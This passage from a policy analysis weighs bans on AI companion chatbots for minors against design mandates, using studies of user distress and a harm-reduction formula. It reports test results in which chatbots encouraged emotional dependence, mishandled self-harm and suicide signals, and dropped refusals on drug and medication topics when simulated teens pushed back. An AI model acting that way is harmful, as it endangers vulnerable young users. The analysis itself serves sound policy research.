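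Where teenagers are likely to go has also changed, because some large companies have closed their companions to them. Meta paused teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide in January 2026 while it developed a version limited to topics such as education, sport and hobbies (Diallo, 2026, *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*). A teenager who wants a character now has to choose between a cautious general-purpose chatbot and a smaller service that may have few safeguards.

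#### A companion is harder to define than a pornography site

People use both pornography and AI companions alone, often on foreign services and with many substitutes available, so adult-site laws are probably the best precedent for how people would evade restrictions on companions. They are a poor guide to which services to restrict, because officials can usually recognize a pornography site by looking at it, while whether a chatbot is a companion depends partly on the conversation. A ban limited to companion apps would miss most of the Australian children who seek personal advice from AI, and a ban on every chatbot that can discuss feelings would also take away homework help.

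This difference makes a ban less likely to reach its target. Surveys in both Australia and the United States found that far more teenagers use general-purpose chatbots than companion apps.

#### A ban can end a relationship

Restricting AI companions may take away something users think of as a friend, whereas a school phone ban takes away a device for a few hours. Do and colleagues collected 30 cases in which a company changed or closed a companion service, including Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors. They had enough Reddit posts to measure the reaction in 19 of these cases. They used software to classify about 7 million posts and comments from 90 days before each change to 14 days after, and used unrelated communities to adjust for general trends.

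Right after an average change, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10%, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by about 11%. If, for illustration, 2% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, the share would have risen to about 2.2%. Stress also rose, then eased over the following days. Suicidal language rose more after changes that removed something users relied on for the relationship than after other changes.

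The results are a warning about how to introduce a ban, but they are little evidence of its long-term effects. Software that looks for certain words can misclassify anger about a deleted character as despair, and the estimated effect on suicidal language is uncertain enough that there may have been none. The team also mostly selected changes that had provoked visible complaints. Most of the changes did not target minors, and the team found no clear sign that those affecting vulnerable groups had worse effects.

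Design mandates could cause the same distress. The team judged that all five restrictions on what companions could say or do had broken the continuity of users' relationships, even though the service stayed open. Under New York's ban on using personal information from earlier sessions, a 16-year-old could feel that a friend had lost her memory.

Ending access gradually and with notice may reduce minors' distress. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt less loss when they knew in advance that an AI interaction would end. Character.AI announced its change in October 2025, limited minors to two hours of chat a day and lowered the limit over the following weeks, according to Fortune (2025). Most children in Australia have never had a companion, so a ban there would cause less distress now than after companions became common.

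#### The company produces every reply

On social media, other users write most of what a child sees, and a platform has to find the harmful part among billions of posts. A chatbot company controls the system that writes every reply, so it can change how the chatbot behaves with all its young users at once. This control gives design mandates a better chance of working with chatbots than they have had with social media, but it does not affect whether a ban would work.

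Tests support this for some harms. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 simulated conversations with an AI model playing a teenager, using scenarios written by clinicians. Another AI model judged the replies against 22 safety criteria. In half of the test conditions, an instruction gave each chatbot the user's age and told it to focus on safety and avoid encouraging emotional dependence. The failure rate was 43.3% without the instruction and 24.9% with it. Failures concerning emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%.

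The instruction hardly helped when a simulated teenager mentioned self-harm, and chatbots still failed to respond properly about 75% of the time. Failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. Without the instruction, failures on diagnosis, medication and drug use rose by 10 to 12 percentage points when the simulated teenager pushed back against a refusal.

### Comparing a ban with a design rule

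A simple calculation shows how evasion and substitutes affect the choice. Count the harm from minors' use of complying services, before any rule, as 1. Under a ban, a share *v* of that use continues through evasion. Another share *s* moves to other services, where it does *g* times as much harm. The rest stops. The ban removes this share of the harm:

1 − v − s × g

A design mandate does better than an access restriction if it removes a larger share of the harm. This comparison uses the evasion formula from the American pornography data, but measures harm instead of hours. Services that ignore the law do not affect the comparison if the same companies would obey either kind of rule.

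Suppose minors spend 100 hours on complying services before a ban. If 40 of those hours continue, 30 move to equally harmful services and 30 stop, the ban removes 30% of the harm. If the substitutes are one and a half times as harmful, the 30 hours that move do as much harm as 45 did before, so the ban removes only 15%. A much weaker design mandate could match that.

All the numbers in this table are assumptions, except that the shares in the fifth row come from American adults on pornography sites.

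| Case | v | s | g | A design rule beats the ban if it removes more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes equally harmful | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1 | 30% |
| Substitutes more harmful | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 15% |
| Substitutes twice as harmful | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2 | 0% |
| Substitutes half as harmful | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 45% |
| Evasion as on pornography sites | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 | 20% |
| Strict enforcement, few substitutes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 80% |

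The value of *g* matters a lot, and the evidence on it is mixed. R Street argues that age checks drive people to more dangerous sites, and cites a study of online searches, apparently the one by Lang and colleagues. But the searches rose for the largest rival site, not for obscure ones, and Brown and colleagues found no sign that time moved to smaller adult sites. For companions, the answer depends on where teenagers go instead. JCOTS cites a 2025 test of 25 chatbots in which testers posed as adolescents in crisis. General-purpose assistants gave specific referrals far more often than companions did (73.3% against 11.1%). A teenager who moves from a companion to ChatGPT may therefore be safer, while one who moves to an offshore service with no safeguards may not.

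The tests by Mock and colleagues give a rough idea of what a design mandate could remove. The drop from 43.3% to 24.9% is a reduction of about 42%, which is above the 30% threshold. For emotional dependence, the reduction is 72%. But a failed test doesn't mean a child was harmed, and chatbots built to encourage attachment may respond less well to an instruction. A law could also push companies to do more than add one instruction.

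The near-zero reduction for self-harm may overstate the case for a ban, because many of the chatbots' failures were missed chances to help. A teenager with no chatbot does not get a crisis referral either. A ban prevents this harm only if, without the chatbot, the teenager would have told someone who could help.

#### Lost benefits

The formula counts only harm. Suppose that the benefits of companions are worth half as much as the harm. In the first case in the table, children lose the benefits of the 30% of use that stops, so the ban's net gain falls from 0.30 to 0.15. A design mandate would also reduce the benefits, because most children in the experiment by Kim and colleagues preferred the warmer chatbot, but it would preserve more of them than a ban. The Week's *How do teens really use AI companions* (2026), written by researchers who study young users, says that Character.AI's restriction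 also ended creative and playful experiments. The company promised minors new ways to make videos and stories with its characters, which would preserve some of this creative use.

#### Evasion of design rules

Minors can evade a design mandate by posing as adults, just as they can evade a ban. If 40% of use escaped the mandate this way, the 42% reduction would shrink to about 25%, and the ban would do better in the first case. Fewer teenagers would probably lie about their age than under a ban, since they could keep using a milder chatbot without lying. If the mandate covered all users, they would gain nothing by lying.

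Companies can weaken design rules too. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to get states to exempt some of their main products. If the most popular chatbot is exempt, a design mandate does nothing for most teenagers, however good its safeguards are. The same is true of a ban whose definition is too narrow to cover that chatbot.

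#### Harm from the relationship itself

The Brookings argument is the strongest reason to prefer a ban even when a design mandate appears to remove more harm. Suppose half of the harm comes from having an artificial friend at all, and the design mandate removes 42% of the other half. The mandate would then remove 21% of the total, less than the ban's 30%.

How far these lessons apply depends on what the rules require. Australia's content codes do not address attachment to chatbots, while New York's law removes much of what makes a chatbot a companion. Nobody has measured how much harm comes from the relationship with the chatbot itself. The three-week Replika trial was too short, and its participants too old, to show whether a 13-year-old with an AI companion would make fewer friends.
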